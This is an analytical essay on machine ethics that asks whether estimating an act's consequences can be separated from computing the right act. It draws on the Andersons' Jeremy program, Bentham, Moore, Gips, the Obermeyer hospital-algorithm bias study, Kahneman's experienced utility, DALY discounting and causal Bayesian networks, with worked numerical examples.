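# Estimating consequences and computing the right action in machine ethics: whether the two tasks are separable

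## The claim that gathering the data and choosing the act are separate tasks

Machine ethics is a field of computer science and moral philosophy that tries to make machines behave acceptably towards the people they deal with. It differs from computer ethics, which deals with how people ought to build and use computers. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, started the research programme of that name. In the published interview *Towards Moral Machines*, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) date the idea to the turn of the century, when most people took it for science fiction. They say one of its original aims was to show that a machine can represent ethics and compute with it.

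Machine ethics may not have a coherent subject. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a weak reading of "having an ethics" reduces it to something nobody would normally accept as enough, while a strong reading requires artificial moral agents, which may not currently exist. This doubt has little effect on what follows, because a machine can take in facts about a situation and output an act whether or not anyone would call it a moral agent.

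The distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents matters more. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson (2007) adopted it in *Machine Ethics* from the philosopher James Moor. An implicit ethical agent is a machine designed to behave well without representing any ethical principle. An explicit ethical agent represents principles and uses them to calculate the best act. The Andersons wanted the explicit kind, largely because only such a machine can justify an act by pointing to a principle. It is also the only kind with a principle that could be separated from the facts it is applied to. The designer of an implicit agent has already chosen how it will act, and the same lines of code may mix facts and choice.

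Anyone who wants to give a machine principles needs a source for them, and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out that no ethical theory is widely accepted. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) sorts the candidate theories in the usual way. Act utilitarianism, the best-known theory that judges acts by their consequences, holds that the right act is the one with the greatest net good for everyone affected, each counted equally. Duty-based (deontological) ethics holds that an act is right when it accords with the moral rules or duties that apply to it. Virtue ethics holds that an act is right when the agent shows virtues such as benevolence or courage in doing it.

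Among consequentialist theories, programmers have found act utilitarianism the most inviting. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) reports the view that nearly all consequentialist machine ethics programs use it. The theory is attractive because it already has the form of a calculation, which adds up the good and bad that each possible act would do and selects the act with the highest total. The drawback is that somebody has to supply the numbers for each act's good and bad effects.

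### What the Andersons claimed

The 2007 article discusses act utilitarianism in response to the worry that ethics may not be computable. In the theory's most popular version, hedonistic act utilitarianism, the good is pleasure and the bad is displeasure. To follow it, an agent must know what pleasure and displeasure each possible act would probably bring to each person, and how intense and lasting each would be. The Andersons conceded that getting this information has been, and will remain, a challenge for AI research in general. But they held that this challenge "can be separated from the challenge of computing the ethically correct action", given the information. They added that a human following the theory would need the same information, so a machine that had it could follow the theory just as well.

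The *estimation task* is to find out what each available act would bring about, that is, whom it would affect, how strongly, for how long and how probably. The *choice task* is to work out which act is right, given those estimates. The *choice rule* is the principle that turns the estimates into a verdict, such as "take the act with the highest total".

Earlier in the same article, the Andersons wrote that their concern was ethical decision making itself, not how a machine would gather the information it needs. They called the decision making a separate challenge because all the information in the world "won't, by itself, generate ethical behavior", and a considerable one because even the experts have not fully codified ethics.

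The two statements defend work on the choice task against opposite objections. A computer scientist might expect ethics to take care of itself once machines know enough. The Andersons reply that knowledge doesn't determine the right act without a principle. A sceptic might object that no machine could ever know enough to be a utilitarian. They reply that people also lack this knowledge, and that the lack doesn't affect how the right act is computed. Together, the replies describe a research programme that can begin without waiting for the rest of AI. *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011) repeats the account of act utilitarianism almost word for word, so the Andersons evidently still accepted it.

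However, their argument shows only that reaching a verdict requires something besides information. It does not show that people or programs that know nothing about this other requirement can supply the information, let alone that separate laboratories can do the two jobs.

### Where the division comes from

The Andersons credit the idea of "moral arithmetic" to Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism in the late eighteenth century. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham listed the circumstances that make a pleasure or pain greater or smaller. For one person, these are intensity, duration, certainty or uncertainty, and propinquity or remoteness, meaning how soon the pleasure or pain will come. To judge what an act tends to produce, Bentham added fecundity, the chance that sensations of the same kind will follow, and purity,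 the chance that sensations of the opposite kind will not. He noted that these two are strictly properties of the act, not of the pleasure. For an act that affects a number of people, he added a seventh circumstance, extent, which is how many people it affects.

The procedure that follows the list is close to an algorithm. The assessor starts with one of the people the act most immediately affects and values each pleasure and pain that it seems to produce at first, then each that it seems to produce afterwards. The assessor totals the pleasures and the pains separately and takes the balance for that person, then repeats this for everybody concerned and works out a balance for the whole community.

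Bentham did not expect anyone to follow this procedure before every moral judgement or act of legislation. He asked people to keep it in mind, and held that the closer they came to it, the more exact their reckoning would be. He also thought that people already reckoned this way about their own interests. In his example, a buyer values an estate in land by how long he will hold it, how certain he is to get it and how soon. The buyer does not consider how intense the pleasures he gets from it may be, because that depends on what each person will do with the land, and nobody can estimate it until the particular pleasures are known.

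Bentham listed what to find out and gave a procedure for using it, but he had no special interest in the line between the two. G. E. Moore was interested in that line. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) complained that moral philosophers had confused the question of what is good in itself with the question of what we ought to do. Answering the second question always requires causal knowledge as well as judgements about value, because to call an act the best thing to do is to say that the act and its consequences together contain more intrinsic value than any alternative would. An act may be obligatory and yet have no value of its own, because all its merit lies in its effects.

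Moore insisted that answering one of these questions does not answer the other. He said that people who confuse them make one of two mistakes. They assume that nothing can be good in itself unless it is attainable, or that whatever is necessary as a means must be good in itself. He thought that distinguishing the questions more clearly would give us a better chance of answering both.

This is the best philosophical support for the Andersons' claim, but Moore drew a slightly different distinction. He separated judgements of value from judgements of cause, whereas the Andersons separated the inputs of a calculation from the calculation itself. Their inputs already contain an answer to Moore's question about value. Someone who records that an act will give a person pleasure of a certain intensity is predicting an effect, but has also decided that pleasure is what should be recorded. The Andersons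 acknowledge this in their 2007 article, where they remark that one needs to know what counts as a good or bad consequence before doing the arithmetic. For Moore, hardly any of the task of choosing an act remains once both his questions are answered, because "right" just means "produces the greatest sum of value". The choice rule is a substantive question only for those who doubt that definition.

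An earlier paper, *Towards the Ethical Robot* (Gips, 1991), shows how easily the line between the two tasks can be redrawn. It lists what a robot would need in order to reason from consequences: ways to describe the present situation, generate possible acts, predict the situation each act would lead to, and evaluate how good situations are. Gips acknowledged the "extreme difficulty" of prediction but held that only the evaluation is the ethical component. His evaluation has the general form Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is person i's pleasure, happiness or goodness and wᵢ is the weight given to that person. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, an altruist gives himself 0 and others a positive weight, and a utilitarian weights everyone equally.

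Gips therefore assigns the measurement of how well off each person would be to the ethical part of the machine, while the Andersons include it in the information that the ethical part receives. Both separate prediction from ethics, but they disagree, apparently without noticing, about where measurement belongs. The definitions above follow the Andersons in counting "how strongly" as part of the estimate.

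### Jeremy and its arithmetic

The Andersons' algorithm takes as input the number of people affected and, for each person under each possible act, three numbers: the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure, for example on a scale from 2 to −2; its duration, for example in days; and the probability that it will occur. The machine multiplies the three and adds the products up:

Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability), summed over every person affected.

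It repeats this for every alternative, and the act with the highest total is the right one.

The formula includes three of Bentham's circumstances, intensity, duration and certainty, as factors, and accounts for a fourth, extent, by summing over people. It has no separate terms for fecundity and purity, though one could include them as Bentham did, by counting each later pleasure or pain as a further item. It omits propinquity, so a day's pleasure next week counts the same as one in thirty years.

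An invented example, not taken from the Andersons, illustrates the arithmetic. An agent can choose between two acts that affect two people, Ann and Ben.

| Act | Person | Intensity | Duration (days) | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ann | +2 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| A | Ben | −1 | 1 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| **A** | **Total** | | | | **2.0** |
| B | Ann | +1 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| B | Ben | 0 | – | – | 0 |
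| **B** | **Total** | | | | **1.8** |

Act A is right, by 2.0 to 1.8. Now suppose that better information lowers the probability of Ann's pleasure under A from 0.5 to 0.45. Her product falls to 2.7, the total for A falls to 1.7, and B is right. The choice rule is the same as before and only an estimate has moved. (The tipping point is a probability of about 0.467, where both acts come to 1.8.)

Changing the rule can also change the right act, even if the estimates stay the same. Gips mentions a proposal to give more weight to people who are worse off, as an answer to the complaint that utilitarianism lets some suffer for the benefit of others. If Ben is badly off and counts double, the original numbers give A a total of 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0, and B is the right act again.

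*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, a program named after Bentham that put the theory into practice. It was simpler than the formula and had no entry for duration. The user describes an act and names a person it affects, then picks one of five levels, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, and one of three likelihoods: very likely, somewhat likely or not very likely. Jeremy converts the levels into 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 and the likelihoods into 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, multiplies each pair, sums the products over the people affected, and displays the act or acts with the highest total. If two acts tie, both are correct under the theory.

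The omission can change the recommendation. In Jeremy's categories, the likelihoods of 0.9 and certainty in the case of Ann and Ben both become "very likely". Act A then scores 2 × 0.5 for Ann minus 1 × 0.8 for Ben, or 0.2, and act B scores 1 × 0.8, or 0.8. Jeremy would recommend B, while the full formula recommends A. Most of the difference comes from the missing durations. With the durations restored and the coarse likelihoods kept, A wins by 2.2 to 1.6. The designer of the input screen therefore influences the verdict before any user estimates anything.

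Jeremy shows that, for this theory, choosing the act is so easy once the numbers exist that a pocket calculator could do it. But Jeremy does not estimate them. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that obtaining the data is a problem for AI in general, and they count it as an advantage of an advisory program that it can prompt people to supply the data. The two tasks are separate in Jeremy in the sense that a person does one and a program does the other. This leaves open whether a machine could do the person's task without knowing what the numbers were for, since the user knew what to estimate from on-screen questions that the programmers had derived from the rule.

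The Andersons expected a utilitarian machine to do the arithmetic strictly where people only guess at the result, to be impartial where people favour themselves and their friends, and to consider more of the possible acts. Only the first of these advantages belongs to the choice task alone. Impartiality also depends on the data, because a program that weights everyone equally will still favour the user's brother if the user enters the brother's mild satisfaction as "very pleasurable". Listing the possible acts belongs to neither task as defined, since one can estimate the effects only of acts that somebody has thought of. Gips made this listing a separate component, while Jeremy left it to the user.

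The Andersons soon moved from utilitarianism to programs that weigh several duties, beginning with the one that *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) lists as W.D. They thought utilitarianism conflicts with firm intuitions about rights and justice, for instance by permitting the killing of one person to save five. Their claim that the two tasks are separate was about act utilitarianism, where it is most plausible.

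### Three senses of "separable"

The Andersons' article supports at least three readings of "can be separated." The distinction matters because two questions can be completely different even when they can't be answered independently.

The weakest reading, *conceptual separability*, is that the two tasks answer different questions, so an answer to one does not settle the other. This is Moore's point applied to machines, and it is the reading that the Andersons' stated reason supports. The case of Ann and Ben illustrates this, since changing an estimate reversed the verdict under a fixed rule, and changing the rule reversed it under fixed estimates. To defeat the claim, one would need a full account of the consequences that forced a single verdict whatever principle one held. Such an account is hard to find, because even if one act were better for every person than the other, a duty-based rule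 could still forbid it, say because it involved a lie. A more promising objection would be that one cannot even describe the consequences without first deciding which act is right. If an estimator had to judge that the act wronged Ben before recording his displeasure as a harm, the data would already include the verdict.

*Informational separability* is the stronger claim that one can make the estimates without knowing the choice rule, and that the rule needs nothing beyond them. The Andersons' words "given this information" suggest this picture, in which the estimates are complete before the rule is applied. Either half of the claim can fail without the other. The first fails if an estimator cannot tell what to measure, or how finely, before knowing the rule. In the example, the difference between 0.5 and 0.45 for Ann's probability matters a great deal, while the difference between 0.9 and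 0.85 hardly matters, but one can learn this only from the rule and the total for B. The second half fails if some defensible rule depends on a fact that the estimates leave out. The Andersons observe that what people deserve depends on their past behaviour, whereas in act utilitarianism only future consequences count. A rule that takes desert into account might therefore need to include what Ann and Ben have done, which the table does not record.

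The third reading, *practical separability*, is the one a laboratory would care about. It holds that people can build, test and improve the two parts separately without making the resulting choices worse. The Andersons relied on something like it when they left information gathering to AI research in general and worked on the rest. If improving one part, by that part's own test, made the whole system's choices worse, that would count against the claim.

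Single cases of that kind are easy to construct. Suppose the true figures are those in the table, so A is right. An estimator that puts Ann's probability under A at 0.6 is wrong by 0.1, but it gives A a total of 2.6 and the machine chooses correctly. A better estimator puts the probability at 0.45, which halves the error, but the machine now chooses B. The example shows that the accuracy of the estimates and the quality of the choices are different measures, so a team that tests only the first has not tested the second. It is far from a refutation, though, because the more accurate estimator may still lead to better choices on average over many decisions.

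*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) raises a more general difficulty for separating the two tasks in practice. It describes moral problems by their breadth, meaning the range of beings whose interests count, and their depth, meaning how much inference it takes to evaluate the ways those beings affect one another. An agent with limited resources has to trade one against the other. The paper treats the familiar ethical theories as strategies that work efficiently under different demands, not as rivals to be the one true account of morality. Many philosophers would reject that last step, and the framework is a formal proposal, not a finding about any machine. But if it is even roughly right, the choice rule that suits a machine depends partly on how much estimating it has the resources to do, so nobody could settle the rule first and treat the estimating as a separate task.

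## Measuring who is affected, how strongly and for how long

The Andersons' formula takes four inputs for each act: whom it affects, how strongly, for how long and how probably. Probability is a matter of prediction. A machine might get the other three from sensors, records or questions to the user, but only after somebody has decided whom to count, what the intensity numbers measure, and how to add up good and bad moments across time. These decisions are at least partly value judgements, even though the three inputs look factual.

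### Who gets a row

Suppose Ann and Ben, from the example above, have a neighbour called Cal. Act A has an even chance of giving Cal one bad day, which scores −1 × 1 × 0.5 = −0.5. Act B does not affect him. Including Cal lowers A's total from 2.0 to 1.5, so B, with 1.8, becomes the right act.

Whether A would give Cal a bad day is a factual question, but more information about Cal would not settle whether his bad day should count. If he is a human bystander, act utilitarianism settles this, since it counts everyone affected equally. That is convenient for a programmer, but it means that the estimator already depends partly on the theory. If Ann were an egoist, her estimator could ignore both Cal and Ben.

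Now suppose that Cal is a dog. The Andersons' algorithm takes as input the number of *people* affected, so Cal gets no row and A is right again. A hedonist has some reason to object, because hedonism holds that pleasure and displeasure matter whoever feels them. What dogs feel, and how intensely, is also a hard factual question. A designer whose program accepts only people has in effect set Cal's pleasure and displeasure to zero without estimating them.

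Future people raise a different problem, because an act can change who will exist. Suppose a child will be born only if the agent does A, and that she would have a mildly pleasant life. If the table gives her a 0 under B, where she never exists, A gets credit for her whole life, but if she is left out of the comparison, A gets none. Philosophers disagree about which is correct, and even complete information about the child's life would not settle the question.

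Gips's formula multiplies each person's good by a weight, which allows scope to be handled inside the choice rule. Leaving Cal out gives the same total as giving him a weight of zero. But a missing row is much easier to overlook than a zero weight, which anyone who inspects the rule can see and dispute. Correcting the omission also requires estimating the effects on Cal from scratch.

### How strongly

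Multiplying and adding numbers from an intensity scale of −2 to 2 makes sense only under some strong assumptions. One is that zero always stands for an experience that is neither good nor bad. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin defend this assumption in *Back to Bentham?* (1997) by comparing pleasure with felt temperature. If someone puts one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a slightly warmer one, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold. What produces the neutral experience varies with the context, but the experience itself stays the same, so it can serve as a natural zero.

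The steps of the scale must also be equal, because the formula treats "very pleasurable" as exactly twice as good as "pleasurable". If it were really only 1.8 times as good, Ann's product under A would fall from 3.0 to 2.7, the total for A would fall to 1.7, and B would win, even though everyone would still rank the experiences in the same order.

The scale is also bounded, so if −2 is the lowest score, a bad headache and an operation without anaesthetic may both get it. A designer who stops at −2 has decided that no suffering counts for more than twice as much as an ordinary displeasure, which hardly anyone would accept if asked directly.

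People have worried most about the assumption that one person's −1 equals another's. Multiplying Ben's figures in the original table, with Cal left out, by a factor k allows for his feeling things more or less intensely than Ann does. The total for A becomes 3.0 − k, so B is right once k is above 1.2, which means that Ben need only feel an ordinary displeasure a little over 20% more strongly than Ann does.

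Kahneman and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that people share a scale. First, the functions relating a stimulus to its reported intensity, such as the sweetness of a drink to the pleasure of drinking it, have similar shapes in different people. Second, in a study of colonoscopy patients at a Toronto hospital, most patients rated their own discomfort every 60 seconds, but an observer in the room did this for 53 of them. The average of the observer's highest and final estimates correlated at 0.71 with those patients' own later evaluations. The doctors' ratings of each patient's overall discomfort correlated at 0.67 with the patients' ratings.

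These are high correlations for judgements about somebody else's pain, and they count against the old view that feelings are too private to measure. But they do not show that one person's unit of feeling equals another's. If Ben felt everything twice as intensely as Ann, but both had learned to use the same words and grimaces for the same injuries, an observer would predict his ratings just as well as hers. A designer might still use a common scale, either on the factual assumption that people do not differ greatly, because there is no sign that they do, or on the moral assumption that a −1 from anybody should count the same, because that seems fair. Both assumptions produce the same table.

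### What the number measures

Even a perfect method of measurement requires a choice of what to measure. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* defines consequentialism as maximising "well-being or utility", which leaves that choice open. The Andersons propose measuring pleasure. Most economists instead measure preference, inferring how much an outcome is worth to people from what they choose. Kahneman and colleagues call the pleasure measure *experienced utility* and the preference measure *decision utility*.

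One thought experiment separates preference from pleasure by describing a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. From the same facts, an estimator of preferences would correctly report that the toasters are equally good for him, while an estimator of pleasure would correctly report that one of them is worse.

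Kahneman and colleagues say that their theory applies only where "a separate value judgment" has already made experience a relevant criterion, and they do not claim that pleasure is all that matters. So the best-known modern attempt to make Bentham's measurements scientific takes the choice of what to measure as given.

Health is a third candidate, and often the obvious one in medicine. But health is difficult to measure, so people may be tempted to substitute something already in the records. The best-documented example of what can result comes from American hospitals in the 2010s.

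Health systems in the United States ran "high-risk care management" programmes, which gave patients with complex needs extra attention from dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places were expensive, so the systems used commercial algorithms to find the patients with the greatest need. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used algorithm, using records from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015. Their main sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to produce a risk score for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors for consideration.

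The score predicted cost accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and the figures were also close among the highest scores. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, because they received less care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

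To see how much this mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer cut-off. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of the automatically identified group who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That result is at the upper end of what a better algorithm could achieve, because the simulation used the patients' actual conditions rather than a forecast. In a more realistic test, they trained new algorithms in the same way on different targets. Among the patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions.

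The doctors who made the later decisions did little to correct the measurement. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been picked at random from those with similar scores. The difference could easily be due to chance.

The choice to predict cost was understandable, since the programme aimed partly to save money and the rest of the industry did the same. A Society of Actuaries evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms also judged them by how well they predicted cost. But if the purpose was to help the patients with the greatest need, the estimator was predicting the wrong quantity, and checking its predictions against later costs could not have revealed this.

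Once someone had specified illness as the target, the researchers trained a new predictor by the same method as the old one and did not have to redesign the rule for allocating places. The case is therefore weaker evidence that prediction and choice are inseparable than it is sometimes taken to be. It does show that whoever picks the target must know what the choice is for. Even illness was a stand-in for benefit, because the health systems were assuming that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme, which is a further claim about cause and effect.

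Afterwards, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, Obermeyer and colleagues offered free help to organisations that wanted to remove bias from health algorithms. The fault is now a standard category, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists "label bias" among the main kinds of bias in data. Its other example is arrest records, which misstate who commits crime because police concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the hospital case again to study how the choice of risk factors affects which patients a score selects. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes an attempt to detect the fault automatically. The method compared total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as targets, using 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data, and the paper reports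 that a sample of this size is enough to find the least biased target.

The most recent re-examination suggests that changing the target does not fully solve the problem. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, used synthetic data from the original study and converted the cost score into a prediction of illness. The converted score had no detectable error on average, but it predicted too little illness for about the sickest third of patient-years and too much for the rest. Black patients were over-represented in that third, and a gap between Black and White patients remained within it. An estimator of the right quantity can therefore be accurate on average and still be wrong about the people the programme is meant to help.

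### How long

Multiplying intensity by duration seems like the least controversial part of the formula. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined an instrument that would record a person's pleasure continuously, so that the quantity of happiness between two times would be the area under the curve. Kahneman and colleagues worked out what one has to accept for something like this area to be the right total. They start from a profile, which gives the level of pleasure or displeasure at each moment of an experience, and assume three axioms:

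1. Adding a neutral period to an experience does not change its total value.
2. Raising the level at any moment never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole, whatever comes before or after it.

Together with some technical conditions, these imply that one profile is better than another exactly when it has the greater value of

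∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is the level at time t and v is a function that never decreases and assigns 0 to the neutral level. If one also accepts that raising two profiles by the same amount for the same length of time never changes which is better, v drops out and the total is simply the area. The Andersons' "intensity × duration" is this last case, applied to an experience whose level stays constant.

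The function v determines how many minutes of mild pain are as bad as one minute of severe pain, and therefore whether a 2 on the scale counts twice as much as a 1. One has to derive v from someone's judgements about which whole experiences are better, because measuring the level at each moment does not supply it. The alternative is to assume the stronger axiom and do without v.

Another consequence is that order makes no difference. A week that starts badly and ends well has the same total as the same week in reverse. Kahneman and colleagues reply to counterexamples by requiring the momentary levels to include any effects of order. If a morning of tennis makes a strenuous afternoon walk less enjoyable, the afternoon's figures will be lower. This seems right for effects on how moments feel, but someone might think an improving life is better than a declining one even if no single moment feels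 any different. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, raises philosophical problems for the assumptions that periods are separable and that their timing does not matter. *Back to Kahneman* raises a more practical problem, that it may be hard to find experiences whose measured levels capture everything relevant and that are independent of whatever they are combined with.

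People do not follow the formula when they look back on their own experiences. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues report, 32 participants each put a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% of participants chose the long one, including 17 of the 21 whose reported pain clearly fell during the extra 30 seconds. In a second group of 37 people, 65% chose the long trial.

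The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus more, so it was worse on any sensible way of adding up moments. The researchers' explanation is that people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its end, and give its duration almost no weight. Most participants knew which trial had lasted longer. When researchers described such episodes side by side, almost everybody picked the shorter one, which makes it easier to regard the original choice as a mistake. The experiments covered only brief episodes in which people were passive, and none mixed pleasant with unpleasant moments, so it isn't clear how far the pattern extends.

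Asking people afterwards how bad something was will mostly miss its duration, so it is better to ask separately how long it lasted and how intense it was on average. Kahneman and colleagues recommend this, and the Andersons' formula takes duration and intensity as separate inputs, although Jeremy did not. The results also matter for the choice between preference and pleasure as the measure, since an estimator based on preferences would count the long trial as better for these people, while one based on pleasure would count it as worse. Kahneman and colleagues ask whether preferences that ignore duration deserve respect, but they do not think their results justify overriding people's choices, since there are other reasons to leave people free.

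### When a year is worth less than a year

Health planners have to add up durations on a much larger scale, usually in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one lost year of full health. A disease causes as many DALYs as the years people lose by dying early, plus the years they live with the disease multiplied by a weight for its severity. The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. The Global Burden of Disease study, an international comparison of the harm from different diseases and injuries, brought the unit into wide use in the 1990s.

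The original DALY gave some lost years more weight than others. The study discounted future years at 3% a year, so a year of health lost later counted for less than one lost now. It also weighted years by age, multiplying a year lived at age x by 0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x). The weight is about 1.5 at age 25 and 0.7 at age 70, so one lost year at 25 outweighed two at 70. Defenders of the age weights argued that young adults support both children and the old. The study dropped both adjustments in its 2010 round and has not used them since.

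An invented example shows how much this can matter. A health service can prevent one person from losing the next 40 years of life, or prevent three people from each losing the next 10. Without discounting, the first option saves 40 years and the second saves 30. With continuous discounting at a rate r, a loss of the next T years counts as

(1 − e^(−rT)) / r.

Discounted at 3% a year, the 40 years count as about 23.3. Each loss of 10 years counts as about 8.6, and the three together count as about 25.9.

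| Option | Years saved | Discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent one loss of 40 years | **40** | 23.3 |
| Prevent three losses of 10 years | 30 | **25.9** |

The preferred option changes at a discount rate of about 2.1%. A planner who received only the discounted figures, labelled "years of life saved", would choose the second option and might never learn that the choice depended on a judgement about time.

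A benefit 40 years away may never arrive, because a cure may appear first or the person may die of something else. The formula already accounts for this by multiplying by probability, so discounting for the same reason would count the uncertainty twice. The remaining reason to discount is the view that a year matters less merely because it comes later. Kahneman and colleagues reject this view for experienced utility. They suggest that economists tolerate discounting because they take the standpoint of somebody choosing now, to whom the near future seems more important, whereas the total value of an experience does not depend on when anyone assesses it. They add that discounting favours acts with immediate benefits and long-term harms, which include many self-destructive habits. Their argument is good if the measure is experience, but it is less decisive for a planner who thinks that the present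 generation may give some priority to its own members.

### Could the estimator report only the facts?

A defender of the Andersons has a natural reply to all of this. The value judgements are real, but they don't have to be in the data. Let the estimator report raw descriptive facts, and let the choice rule decide what to do with them. For a single possible outcome of an act, the rule would then compute something like

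Σᵢ wᵢ ∫ e^(−rt) v(xᵢ(t)) dt,

and average the results over the possible outcomes according to their probabilities. Here xᵢ(t) is a description of how being i fares at time t, and everything else expresses a value judgement. The weight wᵢ determines whether and how much i counts, r is the discount rate, and v turns the description into an amount of good or bad.

The reply works for discounting. The estimator outputs the ages of the people at risk and the years each would lose, without adding them up, so the planner can apply any discount rate or none. The rule can include age weights just as easily.

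Estimation can be separated from the choice of rule when measuring who is affected, but only if the estimator includes every being that any rule it may serve would count. That means animals and possible future people as well as Cal. Kanwal and colleagues describe this burden as breadth, and most of the effort will be wasted if the rule then gives nearly all these beings a weight of zero. In practice somebody will shorten the list first, and deciding whom to leave out is again a value judgement.

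The reply does less well with what to measure. In the hospital case, the estimator could have reported costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions side by side, and this would have been a large improvement. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that health has many dimensions and no single precise measure. A count of chronic conditions treats hypertension and kidney failure as one unit each. A list of diagnoses avoids that, but it misses illnesses that no doctor has recorded, which, as *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes, are more common among people with poor access to care. One can go further back, to blood pressure and laboratory results, as the researchers themselves did. At each stage somebody has chosen what to record and in what detail, and has presumably done so with some purpose in mind. (How much error to tolerate is a further value judgement, and some descriptions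 that other moral theories need, such as "betrayal", are not neutral to begin with.)

Comparisons of intensity between people are the hardest case. The estimator can report what Ben said, his expression and perhaps his heart rate, but there is no raw fact of the form "Ben's −1 is 1.2 times Ann's" for it to report. To turn this evidence into an amount of displeasure, the choice rule needs a psychological theory of how reports and expressions relate to feelings, and that theory can be factually wrong. Moving this judgement into the rule therefore moves a good deal of fact-finding there too, and the choice task then requires more than arithmetic.

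I think the reply therefore preserves conceptual separability fairly easily, but makes informational separability hard to achieve. The estimator can work independently of the choice of rule only if the range of possible rules is specified in advance and its output keeps enough detail for all of them. A less demanding option is to report totals under a few declared conventions, such as with and without Cal and with and without discounting. If the same act comes out best under every convention, nobody needs to settle the value judgement. If the verdicts differ, as they do over Cal, whoever is responsible for the choice can at least see which value judgement they are making.

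## Predicting what an act will cause

Once somebody has decided whom to count and what to measure, the Andersons' formula still requires the probability of each effect. Gips and the Andersons disagreed about where measurement belongs, but both put prediction outside ethics. If any part of estimating consequences can be separated from computing the right action, it should be prediction.

### Seeing and doing

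A causal model represents what causes what, so a machine can use one to predict the effects of an act it has never tried. One common kind is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly influences. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) gives an example with eight yes-or-no variables. A public holiday affects whether at least two operators are on duty at a station. The holiday, the weather and the staffing affect whether the operators are stressed. Staffing and stress affect whether a trolley runs away, a runaway affects whether somebody pulls a lever, and the lever affects which of two groups of people the trolley will hit.

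Eight such variables have 256 possible combinations, so a full table of their probabilities would need 255 independent numbers. The network needs only 22, because each variable needs one probability for each combination of the variables that point to it. To find the probability of any complete combination, the machine multiplies the relevant figures together:

P(x₁, …, x₈) = Π P(xᵢ | the variables pointing to xᵢ).

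The probability of a single event, such as a collision, is the sum of the probabilities of all the combinations of events in which it occurs.

The arrows also let a machine distinguish between what it learns by seeing a lever pulled and what it causes by pulling one. In a simplified version with invented figures, a trolley runs away on 1% of days. The operators pull the lever on 90% of those days and on 1% of the others, and the lever sends any runaway towards a person on a side track. Of the days when the operators pull the lever, 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099), or about 48%, have a runaway. Pulling the lever does not make the trolley run away, so if a machine pulls it on a day chosen at random, the chance of endangering the person is 1%. A machine that learned only from the operators' records would instead predict about 48%. To get the 1% figure, a machine fixes the lever at "pulled", deletes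 the arrow from the runaway to the lever, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

Philosophers disagree about which of these probabilities a rational agent should use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional probability, P(act and outcome) / P(act), while causal decision theory rejects this definition. In the lever case, the two theories will usually agree once the machine includes what it knows about its own reasons for pulling. Where they disagree, the probability the estimator should report depends on which theory the chooser follows. This report defines the estimation task as finding out what each act would *bring about*, which already favors the causal theory.

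### Choosing with a perfect predictor

In both the 2023 preprint and the 2024 journal version of *On the computational complexity of ethics*, Stenseke isolates the choice task by imagining an oracle, a device that answers any question of a certain kind in a single step. Given an act, this oracle returns the moral value of the act's outcome, so it both predicts the outcome and measures its value.

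To choose among n separate acts, the machine queries the value of each and keeps track of the best so far. This takes n queries and, by Stenseke's count, 3 + 5n steps in total. The machine must check every act, because any of them could be the best, but the work grows only in proportion to n. (The printed algorithm starts with a best value of zero, so it would select nothing if every outcome were bad. Starting with the first act's value avoids this.) If each act has several values to add up, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, the number of queries is n times the number of values. For separate acts, then, the Andersons are right that the choice is easy once the estimates exist.

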